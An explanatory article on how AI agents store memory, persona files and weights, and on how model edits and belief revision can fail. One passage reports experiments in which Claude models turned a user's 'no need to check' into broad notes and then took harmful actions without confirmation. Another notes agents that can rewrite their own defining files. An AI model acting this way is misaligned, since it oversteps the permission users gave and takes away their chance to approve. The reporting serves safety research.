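# Editing an AI's memory and core settings without breaking the system

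## The parts of an AI agent that last between sessions

An AI agent combines a language model, which takes in text and produces more text, with software that lets the model receive messages, search files, run programs and send replies. A session is one continuous conversation with its own history. A person who uses an agent for weeks expects it to keep the facts it has learned, its manner and its rules from one session to the next.

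The model's weights, the learned numbers inside it, carry over between sessions because they stay the same until someone trains or edits them. Stored memory (notes, summaries and facts about the user) carries over because the software around the model, called the harness, saves it to disk. The harness also supplies the standing instructions (the agent's rules and persona) again in every session.

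### Weights and how training sets them

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text such as a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the computation again. The weights are the numbers this computation multiplies and adds. Large models have many billions of them.

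Training sets the weights in two stages. In the first, pretraining, developers start from random numbers and run the model over an enormous body of text. At each position they compare the model's prediction with the token that actually follows, and they score the error as

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

where θ stands for all the weights together and x_t for the token at position t. The score L is low when the model gave the real text a high probability. An algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers L, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody enters facts by hand. If the text often mentions that Paris is the capital of France, then weights that make "Paris" likely after "The capital of France is" bring the error down, and the fact settles into the weights as a by-product.

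Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers train the model on example conversations with good replies. They then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or an automatic check scores them, and the weights shift so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Much of a model's character (the values, habits and self-description it gets from training) comes from this stage. Post-training adjusts the same weights that store facts from pretraining, so the model's character is not stored separately from its knowledge.

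After developers release the model, ordinary use does not change its weights. A company may later train a new version on saved conversations, but that is a separate round of training.

### Layers and feed-forward blocks

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and the model computes its prediction from the last layer's output.

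Each layer has two parts, and each part adds its result to the vectors passing through. The attention part moves information between positions, so that the vector for "it" can pick up information from the noun that "it" refers to. The feed-forward block then works on each position separately. In its simplest form it computes

FF(h) = W_out · σ(W_in · h)

Here h is the vector at one position. The matrix W_in expands it, typically to about four times its length, σ sets negative entries to zero or close to it, and W_out brings the result back to the original length. Each row of W_in produces a large number when h resembles that row, and this number determines how much of the matching column of W_out the block adds to the vector. The block therefore works somewhat like a lookup table, recognising patterns and adding the content associated with them. In the classic design, these blocks hold about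 two thirds of a layer's weights. Many large models now have several alternative feed-forward blocks in each layer and use only a few for each token.

Model editing changes a chosen fact by altering a small part of the model's weights. It mostly targets feed-forward blocks, because experiments have traced part of a model's factual recall to them.

### Finetuning and low-rank adapters

Finetuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data. For example, a law firm might finetune a model on its own contracts. As in the original training, the process repeatedly measures the model's error and adjusts its weights. Full finetuning can change every weight, which takes a great deal of computer memory for a large model. It can also make the model less reliable on inputs unlike the new data.

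Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper variant. It leaves an existing weight matrix W as it is and learns a correction to add to it:

W′ = W + B · A

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, where r is a small number such as 8. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full finetuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with r = 8 adjusts 65,536, or 0.4% as many. B and A together form the adapter, which fits in a small separate file. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

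Because the adapter is stored separately from W, it is the closest that weights come to a note someone can delete. While it is attached, however, its correction is part of every computation that passes through W, even when the question has nothing to do with the new data.

### How the harness rebuilds the model's input

A model keeps no record of a call after it ends. The next call starts from the same weights and whatever text the harness sends. If a user asks "And the second one?", the model can answer sensibly only because the harness has sent the earlier conversation along with the question.

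The context window is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can handle in one call. It normally begins with the system prompt, a block of instructions that the harness places before the conversation and that the model learned to follow in post-training. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a session of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, with a window of 200,000 tokens. The system prompt, which the user never sees, takes up 4,200 of them before the user types anything. It is followed by instruction files, retrieved records, the conversation so far and the output of any tools the agent has used.

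The model receives all of this as one long sequence of tokens. A fact can influence an answer from the context window, where the harness has just put it, or from the weights, where training left it, and the answer alone often doesn't show which.

### One message through OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source harness that people run on their own machines and talk to through apps such as WhatsApp or Discord. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, an introduction by Bau Lab at Northeastern University, describes several agents that the lab and its collaborators run on OpenClaw. Some use Anthropic's Claude models and others use Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The files that define an agent are plain text, so an owner can keep them when switching to a different model.

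Suppose a bakery owner asks such an agent, "Where should we order boxes this month?" As freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains, the software first converts the message into a standard form with sender, text and attachments. It then passes the message to the right agent and session, and handles each session's messages one at a time.

The harness then assembles the model's input. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the harness builds the system prompt from its own base prompt, a list of skills (instruction files for particular tasks), the agent's workspace files, and any settings specific to that run. It adds the conversation and calls the model. If the output is a request to use a tool, such as a search through old notes, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the input and calls the model again. When the reply is complete, the harness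 sends it to the owner and saves the exchange.

Most of what distinguishes one agent from another is in its workspace files. The table is based on the file lists in OpenClaw's *Agent runtime* and *Agent workspace*, and on the writing rules in its *Memory architecture*.

| File | Contents | When it enters the model's input | Intended writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions | Every session | Humans only |
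| SOUL.md | Persona, tone, boundaries | Every session | Disputed (see below) |
| IDENTITY.md | Name and style | Every session | The first-run setup |
| USER.md | The user's preferences, as directives | Every session, if its origin is trusted | A background process, or the agent at the user's request |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions | Main private session, if its origin is trusted | A background process, or the agent at the user's request |
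| Daily notes | Observations from each day | When a search finds them, or after a reset | The agent |

*Workspace Structure*, an outside guide to OpenClaw's source code, lists the harness's file order as of April 2026: AGENTS.md, SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md, USER.md, TOOLS.md, BOOTSTRAP.md and MEMORY.md. The current documentation now folds TOOLS.md into AGENTS.md, and BOOTSTRAP.md exists only until the first-run setup is finished. Rules and persona come first and learned material last. According to Nous Research's *Prompt Assembly*, Hermes, a different agent, similarly puts SOUL.md in a stable first layer and memory in a more changeable one.

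A line in one of these files does not always reach the model. By default, OpenClaw cuts off USER.md at 4,000 characters, any other file at 20,000, and all the files together at 60,000. The rest stays on disk, and the model sees it only if it looks the file up with a tool. OpenClaw does not load MEMORY.md in group chats. According to the July 2026 version of OpenClaw's *System prompt*, helper agents that the main agent starts for side tasks receive only AGENTS.md and TOOLS.md of these files. A rule that the bakery owner had put in SOUL.md would therefore not reach a helper comparing box prices.

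The harness refreshes MEMORY.md and USER.md on every turn, so a correction there takes effect with the next message. The documentation is less clear about the other files. According to the May 2026 version of OpenClaw's *System prompt*, they enter the context window on every turn, but according to the current version, the harness inserts them on the first turn of a new session. It is therefore safer to start a new session before judging an edit to SOUL.md.

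The model normally gets daily notes only through a search. The search ranks them by how well they match the query, how important the writer marked them and how recent they are. The recency factor halves every 30 days, so an old note about a box supplier can drop out of the results even if nobody deleted it.

### Who can change the files

In OpenClaw, a scheduled background process called dreaming writes most of the durable memory. It goes through recent notes and transcripts, picks out items that have repeatedly proved useful, and has a model merge them into MEMORY.md or USER.md. Hard-coded rules keep out anything that came from web pages or strangers. The agent can also write to these files directly when the user asks it to remember something.

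An agent may also add to its notes just before compaction, the step in which the harness replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary because the context window is full. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes a silent turn that the harness runs first, prompting the agent to save anything important to the day's notes because the summary may lose it.

OpenClaw's pages give conflicting guidance on who should edit the persona file, SOUL.md. *Memory architecture* reserves AGENTS.md and the other instruction files for human writers. The *SOUL.md template*, the starter text that new agents receive, ends with "This file is yours to evolve" and asks the agent to tell the user about any change. *Default AGENTS.md* also instructs the agent to keep SOUL.md current.

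In practice, an agent's technical permissions determine which files it can edit. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* warns that a session can edit MEMORY.md, USER.md or any other workspace file if its tools allow it, and Bau Lab found that its own agents can rewrite every file that defines them. A "humans only" rule is therefore just a convention unless the owner restricts the agent's file and command tools.

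The facts and habits a model learned in training are stored in its weights. No file in the workspace lists these facts and habits, and the harness can't change them by editing its files. OpenClaw's promise that "there is no hidden state" is a fair description only of what an agent picks up in use, since the owner can open every note in a text editor. Only someone who holds the weights can edit them, so an owner whose agent calls a model on a company's servers can at most use whatever finetuning service the company offers.

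### One request, several places to change

Suppose the agent recommends a supplier whose last two deliveries were late, and the bakery owner replies, "Stop recommending this supplier."

An agent may recommend a supplier because of a line in MEMORY.md, written in the spring, that praises the supplier's prices. Deleting that line may not stop the recommendation, because the same praise may remain in a daily note or a saved transcript, and the supplier may be so well known that the model would suggest it from training alone.

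The owner could instead add a rule to AGENTS.md against recommending the supplier. This leaves every trace of the supplier in place, and it works only if the harness loads the rule and the model follows it.

Someone with access to the weights could instead alter them so that the model no longer names the supplier when a user asks about boxes. This would work without a note or rule, but it would affect every other agent running on the altered weights. It might also change the model's output about other suppliers, or about this one when a user asks for its address.

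These are all ways of editing the agent, and the owner's four-word request could refer to any of them. Which one does what the owner meant, and what else in the agent would it change?

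## What separates a stored memory from a core setting

A stored memory is a record of something an agent picked up in use, such as a customer's address, and the agent's owner expects it to change when the facts do. A core setting is a part of the agent that someone intends to keep fixed: its rules, its persona, or the dispositions that training left in its weights. When a bakery owner tells the agent to drop a supplier, the owner expects a memory to change but the agent's manners and caution with money to stay the same.

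That definition depends on intention, which doesn't show in the text. Once the harness has assembled the model's input, a saved fact and a standing rule are both part of the same token sequence. Finding out whether a particular line works as a memory or as a core setting requires looking at properties that can be checked.

### Five criteria

- Write access: who can change the item. This may be the agent, its owner, the developer who set it up, or only the company that holds the weights.
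- Loading: how often the item reaches the model.
- Dependence: how much other behaviour changes if the item changes. A supplier's phone number matters to one task, while "ask before spending money" matters to dozens.
- Visibility: how easily a person can notice a change and tell what difference it makes.
- Reversibility: how easily someone can bring back the earlier behaviour, which may take more than bringing back the earlier text.

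The table applies them to an OpenClaw agent. The entries on dependence are rough judgements, since measuring dependence takes experiments.

| Item | Write access | Loading | Dependence | Visibility | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | The owner, and the agent if its tools allow | Every main session | Tone and boundaries in most replies | High, as one short text file | The file is easy to restore |
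| A line in MEMORY.md | A background process, the agent, the owner | Main private sessions | Anything from one fact to every task | The words are visible, their effect less so | The line is easy to delete, but copies may remain |
| A daily note | Mainly the agent | When a search finds it | Usually one topic | Low in practice, because there are so many | As for MEMORY.md |
| The model's weights | Whoever holds them | Every call | Everything | Only through behaviour | Complete with a saved copy, hard without one |

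The criteria conflict. SOUL.md holds the persona and MEMORY.md holds memories, but the two files are loaded in nearly the same way and have overlapping write access. A company that kept the old weights file can completely undo any edit to the weights, even though they look like the most permanent part of the agent. The bakery owner may find it harder to remove one sentence about a supplier once that sentence has spread into several notes and transcripts.

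Claude Code's two kinds of memory file differ mainly in who writes them. The user writes CLAUDE.md, and the model writes its own notes, called auto memory. Claude Code loads both at the start of every conversation, but only the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the notes. Anthropic's documentation describes both as "context, not enforced configuration", so even a rule the user wrote only influences the model. To block an action outright, Anthropic points users to permission settings and to hooks, scripts that run before a tool call. The client software enforces these whatever the model decides.

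*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting state, uses a different list of six criteria. Two of them, mutability and recoverability, roughly match write access and reversibility. The other four are authority (what permits an item to influence an action), scope (which users and tasks it applies to), provenance (where it came from) and actionability (whether it serves as evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act). Scope and provenance matter a good deal in the hard cases below.

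### When the persona is one more block of text

A stored memory and a core setting can differ very little, as in Letta, a framework for building agents with long-term memory. Letta's *Memory blocks (core memory)* describes a block as a piece of text with a label, a description and a size limit. Most chat agents have two blocks, a "persona" block for the agent's account of itself and a "human" block for facts about the user. The harness puts both at the front of the model's prompt, in the same format, on every call.

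By default, the agent can rewrite either block with its memory tools. In Letta's example, an agent that has mentioned liking vanilla ice cream writes this into its persona block so that it will give the same answer next time. The agent has then made a passing remark part of its persona, using the same tools that save a user's name to the human block.

The blocks differ in their labels and descriptions, which the model uses to work out what belongs in each. To stop the agent's tools from changing a persona, a developer must set a separate field, `read_only`, to true, after which only the developer can edit that block. Setting the flag doesn't change the block's wording. It works on any block, so a developer could lock the user's name and leave the personality editable.

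Several agents can share a block, so someone editing it for one agent also changes it for the others that depend on it. Deleting the block removes it from every agent that had it attached.

Letta has since moved to a file system under version control. In Letta's *MemFS*, persona.md and human.md are in the same folder, and the system records every edit in git. This makes changes to both files equally easier to see and undo, so it does not set the persona apart. According to an earlier version of Letta's *MemFS*, the agent also moves files in and out of the folder that the harness loads on every turn. Such an agent controls whether an item is loaded as well as how it is worded.

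### Designs that keep part of the agent fixed

Some developers build this separation into their software. SemaClaw, an open-source harness from the appliance maker Midea, keeps the persona file in a fixed identity directory and project instructions in a working directory. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *SemaClaw* that the "soul" stays the same for the agent's lifetime, while the workspace can change during a session. The agent's accumulated memory goes between them, and each part enters the input under its own heading. They argue that mixing learned material with identity makes an agent's behaviour shift unpredictably as its memory grows.

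Besides keeping the file fixed, the harness has to keep the soul text in the agent's context. SemaClaw compacts the conversation when the context window is about three quarters full, and a summary replaces everything in it, including the soul text that the harness inserted at the start of the session. The harness then has to insert the text again. Otherwise, the agent would run without its persona even though the file on disk is unchanged.

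*Persona—Execution Separation* (Xi, 2026) lets users edit most of what SemaClaw locks as the soul. Xi works on "digital employees" for financial institutions, where staff keep adjusting an agent's instructions and tone while auditors need a stable record of what it did. Xi therefore fixes a "core identity", which consists of the agent's name, its entry in the staff list, the limits of its role and the procedures it may start. Tone, self-presentation and everyday instructions belong to a "surface persona" that anyone with access may edit without approval.

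Xi starts from the fact that a persona and an instruction to act are both just text in a language model's context. Nothing in that text reliably shows whether an edit changes the agent's tone or its actions. A system that allows free edits to the persona but strictly controls actions therefore needs a way to label each change, a checkpoint outside the model's context, and a record that persona edits can't alter. Xi puts the persona and task execution in separate domains with such a checkpoint between them. In tests on a pilot system and on coding agents, crossing between the domains took under 0.2% of total running time. Xi presents this as the lowest-overhead arrangement found and doesn't claim that others are impossible. By Xi's own premise, though, an edit to the surface persona could still affect which of its permitted procedures the agent starts, and when.

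Xi rejected a second, read-only copy of the persona because the two copies might fall out of step. MicroVerse, a simulation for studying how agents revise their self-descriptions, keeps two copies because the two can diverge. Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *MICROVERSE*, placed 25 agents on a grid where they needed water to survive. Each agent had an initial profile of values, moral boundaries, personality and goals that nobody could alter, and a current profile that began as a copy. The agent could edit the current profile only during reflection, which the harness triggered when the importance scores of new memories added up to a threshold.

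In single runs of 40 time steps, five agents changed their profile at a threshold of 40, two at 80 and one at 150. In this design, how firmly an agent held to its identity depended partly on a number set in the harness. The fixed original profile did not prevent change, but it let the researchers measure it. Ng and colleagues caution that an edited profile is a change in what the agent states about itself and doesn't establish that the agent acts differently. Showing the model both profiles may also suggest to it that some change is due.

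Storing identity and memory in separate files also doesn't guarantee that they affect behaviour independently. The small open-source system soul.py keeps an identity file apart from a memory log, and its developer treats their effects on behaviour as independent. Menon (2026), in *Persistent Identity in AI Agents*, concedes that this is an idealisation, since the memory log shapes how the model interprets the identity file.

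### Scoring the layers

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, combines several of these properties into one number. The framework divides an agent into five layers: pretraining, post-training, self-narrative (persona files and role prompts), memory, and any changes to the weights that the agent's own activity brings about after release. For each layer, Tallam defines a governance load, a rough measure of how much oversight the layer needs:

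g = μ · c · (1 − r) / (o + ε)

Here μ is how often the layer changes, c is how strongly it affects later behaviour, r is how reversible a change is, and o is how observable it is, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant ε, set to 0.05, keeps the result finite when o is close to zero.

| Layer | μ | c | r | o | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Post-training | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
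| Self-narrative | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Later weight changes | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

For memory, the numerator is 0.70 × 0.80 × (1 − 0.35) = 0.364 and the denominator is 0.55 + 0.05 = 0.60, which gives a score of about 0.61. That is about 25 times the persona file's score. Tallam chose these values to illustrate the idea and didn't measure them, so the ratio is only as reliable as those guesses.

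The formula still helps show how the properties interact. Because it multiplies them, a layer can score low for opposite reasons. Pretraining scores 0.07 because it hardly ever changes, although everything depends on it. The persona file changes constantly but scores 0.02 because anyone can read and restore it. The score therefore doesn't measure how important or central a layer is.

The persona score is also the least reliable. Its reversibility, r, is set at 0.95 on the assumption that restoring the file restores the agent, but in Tallam's own small experiment about two thirds of a shift in behaviour remained after the file was restored. Setting r to 0.32 to match that result raises the persona score from 0.02 to 0.32. The remaining shift may have come from memories saved in the meantime and so belong in the memory row, but then the two layers aren't separate enough to score one at a time.

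### Three hard cases

Suppose the bakery owner has approved ten routine emails about boxes and then types, "no need to check with me". The agent saves the note "never ask before sending". The note is a stored memory by write access, since the agent wrote it and can rewrite it, but a core setting by dependence, since it governs every message the agent will send. It also conflicts with the instruction in OpenClaw's starter persona to check before outbound actions that nobody requested.

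In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested this situation by having Claude models carry out 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the model asked for confirmation, the user replied that it needn't keep asking, and the model wrote a note about this. The researchers then loaded the note into new sessions with simulated tasks where acting without checking would do serious harm. Without a note, the models took the unsafe action in under 1% of runs. With one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66 to 81% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35 to 58%, depending on the type of task. The notes affected everyday tasks about as much as coding tasks.

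The wording was part of the cause. A model judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user had allowed. One read, "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". But the ratings didn't consistently predict how often the agent acted unsafely, so someone who reads the notes can't reliably pick out the dangerous ones. Raw transcripts of the same conversations, which kept the original context, also raised the rates of unsafe actions, though usually by less.

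A preference that turns into a general rule raises a similar problem. In another part of the experiment, users asked the agent to prioritise speed on the task at hand. Between 77 and 99% of the resulting notes, depending on the model, recorded speed as a standing goal, and only 32 of 575 tied it to that task. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that, after repeated rewriting, the memory of an agent in a science game recommended heat sources for all tasks about changing a substance's state, including those that called for cooling. Both rules arose because the model left out the original scope when it condensed what had happened, not because anyone decided to add them.

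Summarising can also erase who said something. For *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 350 pairs of conversation histories. In one version of each pair, the user stated a fact or decision. In the other, it came only from a source that couldn't speak for the user, such as an outside document or the assistant's own suggestion. They tested 49 combinations of model and memory-writing method, and 48 of them stored at least some claims from the unauthorised source as if the user had backed them. On average this happened to 18% of such claims, but the models dropped most of the others. About two thirds of the claims they kept were given authority they shouldn't have had. When Zhan and colleagues had the system save a source label with each memory, unauthorised actions in their full test fell from 16.9% to zero, and the agent completed as many legitimate tasks as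 before. None of the five criteria would have revealed this problem, because two notes can have the same wording, loading and write access even if only one was authorised.

Whether the weights are fixed depends on who wants to change them. Tallam calls pretraining "effectively fixed from the agent's own point of view", and the bakery owner can't alter it either if the model runs on a company's servers. The company can train the model further and shift even its character. Whoever configures the agent can switch to a different model. In Letta's example code, the model is one parameter, such as "openai/gpt-4o-mini", next to the memory blocks. Changing that line replaces every weight at once and leaves the persona and the notes in place. The owner may therefore be able to replace the whole model in a few seconds, even without being able to adjust a single fact in it.

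### Two meanings of "core"

People call part of an agent "core" either because much depends on it or because it is hard to change. These two properties often occur together, so they are easy to confuse, but each also occurs without the other, and some parts have neither.

| | Easy to change | Hard to change |
|---|---|---|
| Much depends on it | An editable persona file; the note "never ask before sending" | The dispositions that training gave the model |
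| Little depends on it | A supplier's phone number in MEMORY.md | The supplier's old address, learned in pretraining |

Letta's name for its blocks, "core memory", refers to something else again, namely that the harness always loads them.

How hard an item is to change is a poor guide to how much the change matters. Correcting an old address in the weights is a hard technical problem, even though the address hardly matters. But an agent can rewrite its own permission to send email while tidying its notes. Items that are easy to change and affect a great deal need the most protection, which the harness can provide by locking the file or requiring approval for the action itself.

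Locking a persona block makes it harder to change but doesn't reduce how much depends on it. If the developer later unlocks the block and alters one sentence, the agent's behaviour can change as widely as if the block had never been locked. Requiring the owner's approval for outgoing messages does reduce what depends on the text, because a mistaken note can no longer lead the agent to send an email without consent.

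## What it means to change one thing and leave the rest intact

To check an edit like the one the bakery owner asked for, someone has to specify which of the agent's answers should change and which should stay the same. For some answers, this isn't clear from the request.

An edit succeeds if the answers that should change do so as intended and the rest of the system stays within a tolerance the editor set beforehand. An edit breaks the system if it pushes something that should have stayed the same, such as a fact, skill or habit, outside that tolerance. Both definitions compare the system with its earlier state, so an edit hasn't broken a model's arithmetic if the model was just as bad at it before.

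### The standard tests

Research on model editing usually treats a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). An edit replaces the object o with a new one, o*, for example Lyon. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, list three things that researchers normally check:

- Efficacy: the model completes "The capital of France is" with "Lyon".
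- Paraphrase: it also answers "Lyon" when the question has a different wording.
- Specificity, or locality: it still gives Berlin as the capital of Germany.

Current methods do well on efficacy and paraphrases. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 2,000 sequential edits to Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. With AlphaEdit, a widely used editing method, the model scored 98% on efficacy and 94% on paraphrases, but only 66% on specificity.

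High scores can partly reflect lenient scoring. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier work typically counts an edit as successful if the new answer has become more probable than the old one. A model that gives Lyon a probability of 3% and Paris 2% would pass, even though it would nearly always say something else. Many tests also feed the model the correct answer token by token as it responds (teacher forcing), so an early mistake can't affect the rest of the answer. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports that success rates fell for every method when models had to generate the whole answer themselves.

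### What the standard tests leave out

A model can pass all three tests even if its answers contradict each other. Liu and colleagues edited models to give English as the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, along with 2,000 similar changes. They then gave the models the opening "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", which an edited model should not complete with "English". After editing with MEMIT, an established method, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer for 98% of the ordinary sentences, but also for 69% of the negated ones. The figure for negated sentences was 87% on one dataset and 6% on another, although fewer of the edits had worked on the second.

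Liu and colleagues also asked edited models whether the new statement was true or false. After MEMIT edits, Qwen2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, produced the new answer 93% of the time but judged the matching statement correctly only 37% of the time. Liu and colleagues suspect that the edits create a shortcut from the subject's name to the new word that depends little on the meaning of the words between them.

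The standard tests also don't measure general ability, such as writing code, or judgement, such as noticing that a plan is unwise. Questions about other countries' capitals wouldn't show whether an edit had damaged either.

They also don't cover reversibility. Restoring a saved copy of the weights removes every edit made since the copy, but removing one edit while keeping the others is harder. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) describes a method that splits the edited weight matrix into components and shrinks those that carry the unwanted edit. The method largely preserved the other edits, but it relies on edits remaining separable, and its designers expect that only when there are not too many edits.

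The old fact may also survive an edit. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) introduces a learned addition to the prompt that steers an edited model back towards its earlier answer without changing the weights. This hardly matters to someone correcting an outdated address, but it matters a great deal to someone who edited the model to remove private information.

### Moving France's capital to Lyon

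More thorough tests would catch many of these failures, but the request to "change only this fact" would often still allow more than one result.

Suppose an edit makes a model name Lyon as the capital of France, however the question is worded, and changes none of its other answers. The model still answers that the foreign embassies are in Paris and that embassies to France are in the capital. These three answers contradict each other. To remove the contradiction, the editor has to change something else, and there is more than one way to do it.

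The theory of belief revision makes this precise. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published its dominant version, known as AGM after their initials, in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) sets out its three operations. Expansion adds a belief, contraction removes one, and revision adds a belief while removing whatever would conflict with it. If K is the set of current beliefs and l is the new one, then

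K * l = (K ÷ ¬l) + l

In words: first remove enough from K that it no longer implies that l is false, then add l. Take a tiny K with three beliefs:

- c: Paris is the capital of France.
- r: Embassies to France are in its capital.
- e: Embassies to France are in Paris.

The new belief l is that Lyon is the capital. A country has only one capital, so l contradicts c, the belief that Paris is the capital, and c must be removed. But r (embassies are in the capital) and e (the embassies are in Paris) together imply c, so one of them must be removed too. The largest sets of old beliefs consistent with l are therefore {r} and {e}, which are called remainders in AGM. Adding l to {r} implies that the embassies are in Lyon, while adding l to {e} keeps them in Paris and makes France an exception to the rule.

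Each option gives up exactly two of the three original beliefs, so preferring the smallest change doesn't settle which one to choose. A cautious editor could keep only the beliefs that all the remainders share, but here they share none, so the location of the embassies would become an open question. The full theory includes every logical consequence of K, which makes the sets far larger but still leaves a choice. AGM therefore needs a selection function, a rule for picking the best remainders, and the edit request doesn't supply one.

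With more than three beliefs, there are more choices. The table shows three ways Lyon could be the capital. The last resembles the Netherlands, where Amsterdam is the capital but the government and most embassies are in The Hague.

| Question | The government moves next year | Lyon has always been the capital | Only the title moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the German embassy? | In Paris, then Lyon | Lyon | Paris |
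| Where did parliament meet in 1900? | Paris | Probably Lyon | Paris |
| Do the history books need changing? | Only by adding a chapter | Yes, for centuries back | Hardly |
| Who rejects the treaty in "Paris rejects treaty"? | The government, in older headlines | Perhaps only the city council | The government |
| Where is the Eiffel Tower? | Paris | Unclear, as it was built for a world's fair that Lyon might have hosted | Paris |

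In every column, a "Parisian" is someone from Paris, so the dictionary definition can stay. But French people also use the word for a remote political class, and that use would make little sense if Paris had never been the seat of power. Even for a single word, an editor would have to decide which associations depend on the edited fact.

### Central beliefs and entrenchment

The philosopher W. V. Quine described this freedom decades before AGM. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), he compares all our knowledge to a fabric that touches experience only at its edges. When an experience conflicts with our knowledge, we have to re-evaluate some statements, and their logical connections force us to re-evaluate others. But we have "much latitude of choice" about which statements to re-evaluate. He argues that we can keep any statement if we change enough elsewhere, and that no statement is immune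 to revision, including the laws of logic.

Quine accepts that some changes are small. He places some statements near the edge, meaning that we would readily revise them in response to a particular experience, such as the statement that there are brick houses on Elm Street. If we walked down the street and saw none, we would drop that statement and a few related ones, because we tend to disturb the whole system as little as possible. The statements of physics and logic are closer to the centre. Cohen and colleagues make a similar distinction when they define an edit's severity as the number of other facts it affects. Moving Rome from Italy to France would be severe, while giving the musician Prince an extra sibling would not.

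Gärdenfors's idea of entrenchment offers a way to choose between revisions. Beliefs that are more useful for explaining and investigating things are more entrenched, and when beliefs conflict, the least entrenched should be given up. A law of nature is normally more entrenched than a single observation. Similarly, if France's capital is changed to Lyon, the general rule that embassies are in the capital might be more entrenched than the belief that they are in Paris, so the embassies would move to Lyon. Someone thinking of the Netherlands, where embassies are in The Hague and not in the capital, Amsterdam, might rank the two beliefs the other way round. If the two are equally entrenched, both should be given up.

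An entrenchment ranking can therefore determine the result, but someone has to supply the ranking along with the edit, and the ranking may change as beliefs do. According to *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of the field, the original AGM rules don't constrain how a revision should depend on earlier ones. This is a serious gap for anyone planning hundreds of edits to the same model.

### Testing edits against an ideal reasoner

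*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that model editing has inherited these problems. Someone who learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots could conclude that both are American, both are Canadian, or both are from somewhere else. Similarly, learning that Britain's prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street leaves the new address open. A reasonable answer depends on what else the model already treats as true, which editing tests rarely examine.

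Which other beliefs should change also depends on where the new information came from. A person who hears that the Space Needle is in London can consider who said so and why, and in Quine's account, a person revising their beliefs has the experience that prompted the revision. A typical edit request contains only the sentence and the new answer.

Hase and colleagues then built a small world in which the right revision is known exactly. They generated 204 million tokens of text from about 100,000 facts in Wikidata, a public database, and trained a model with 83 million weights on it. Some facts in this world made others more likely, so where a person had studied, for instance, affected their probable occupation. A separate statistical model, based on Bayes' rule for updating probabilities, calculated how far each belief should shift after an edit.

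The team edited the language model with a form of low-rank finetuning and looked at cases where the change should have altered a related fact about the same person. The edits were close to perfect by the standard tests, since the model gave the requested new answer every time and its answers about other people hardly changed. But on the related facts, the model agreed with the ideal reasoner only 1% of the time. The model was tiny by current standards and had not learned what words like "not" mean, so the 1% is weak evidence about larger models. It does show that an edit can pass a test of locality and still fail badly on related facts.

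The ideal reasoner also had a single right answer only because Hase and colleagues specified which facts depended on which, and how much weight the new evidence should carry against the old. An ordinary edit request includes neither. With different choices, the same edit would have had a different correct result.

### Ripple effects

Cohen and colleagues introduced the term "ripple effects" for the further changes that an edit implies. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, tests whether a model draws simple logical conclusions from an edit, combines it with other facts, and applies it when the subject goes by another name. It also tests whether the model keeps related facts that the edit shouldn't change. If an edit gives Prince a brother, the model should list Prince as that brother's sibling and still name the same mother for Prince.

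In tests on models from before 2024, three weight-editing methods had average accuracies between 38 and 66%, counting only edits that had worked and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", did better, beating the editing method ROME by 29 percentage points on average with the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model. A model can use a fact in its context window when reasoning about a question, whereas a small change to the weights may affect little beyond the sentence it was made for.

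More recently, Huang and colleagues tested five editing methods on RippleEdits using GPT-J, an open model from 2021, and found that the problem persists. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly, but 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong.

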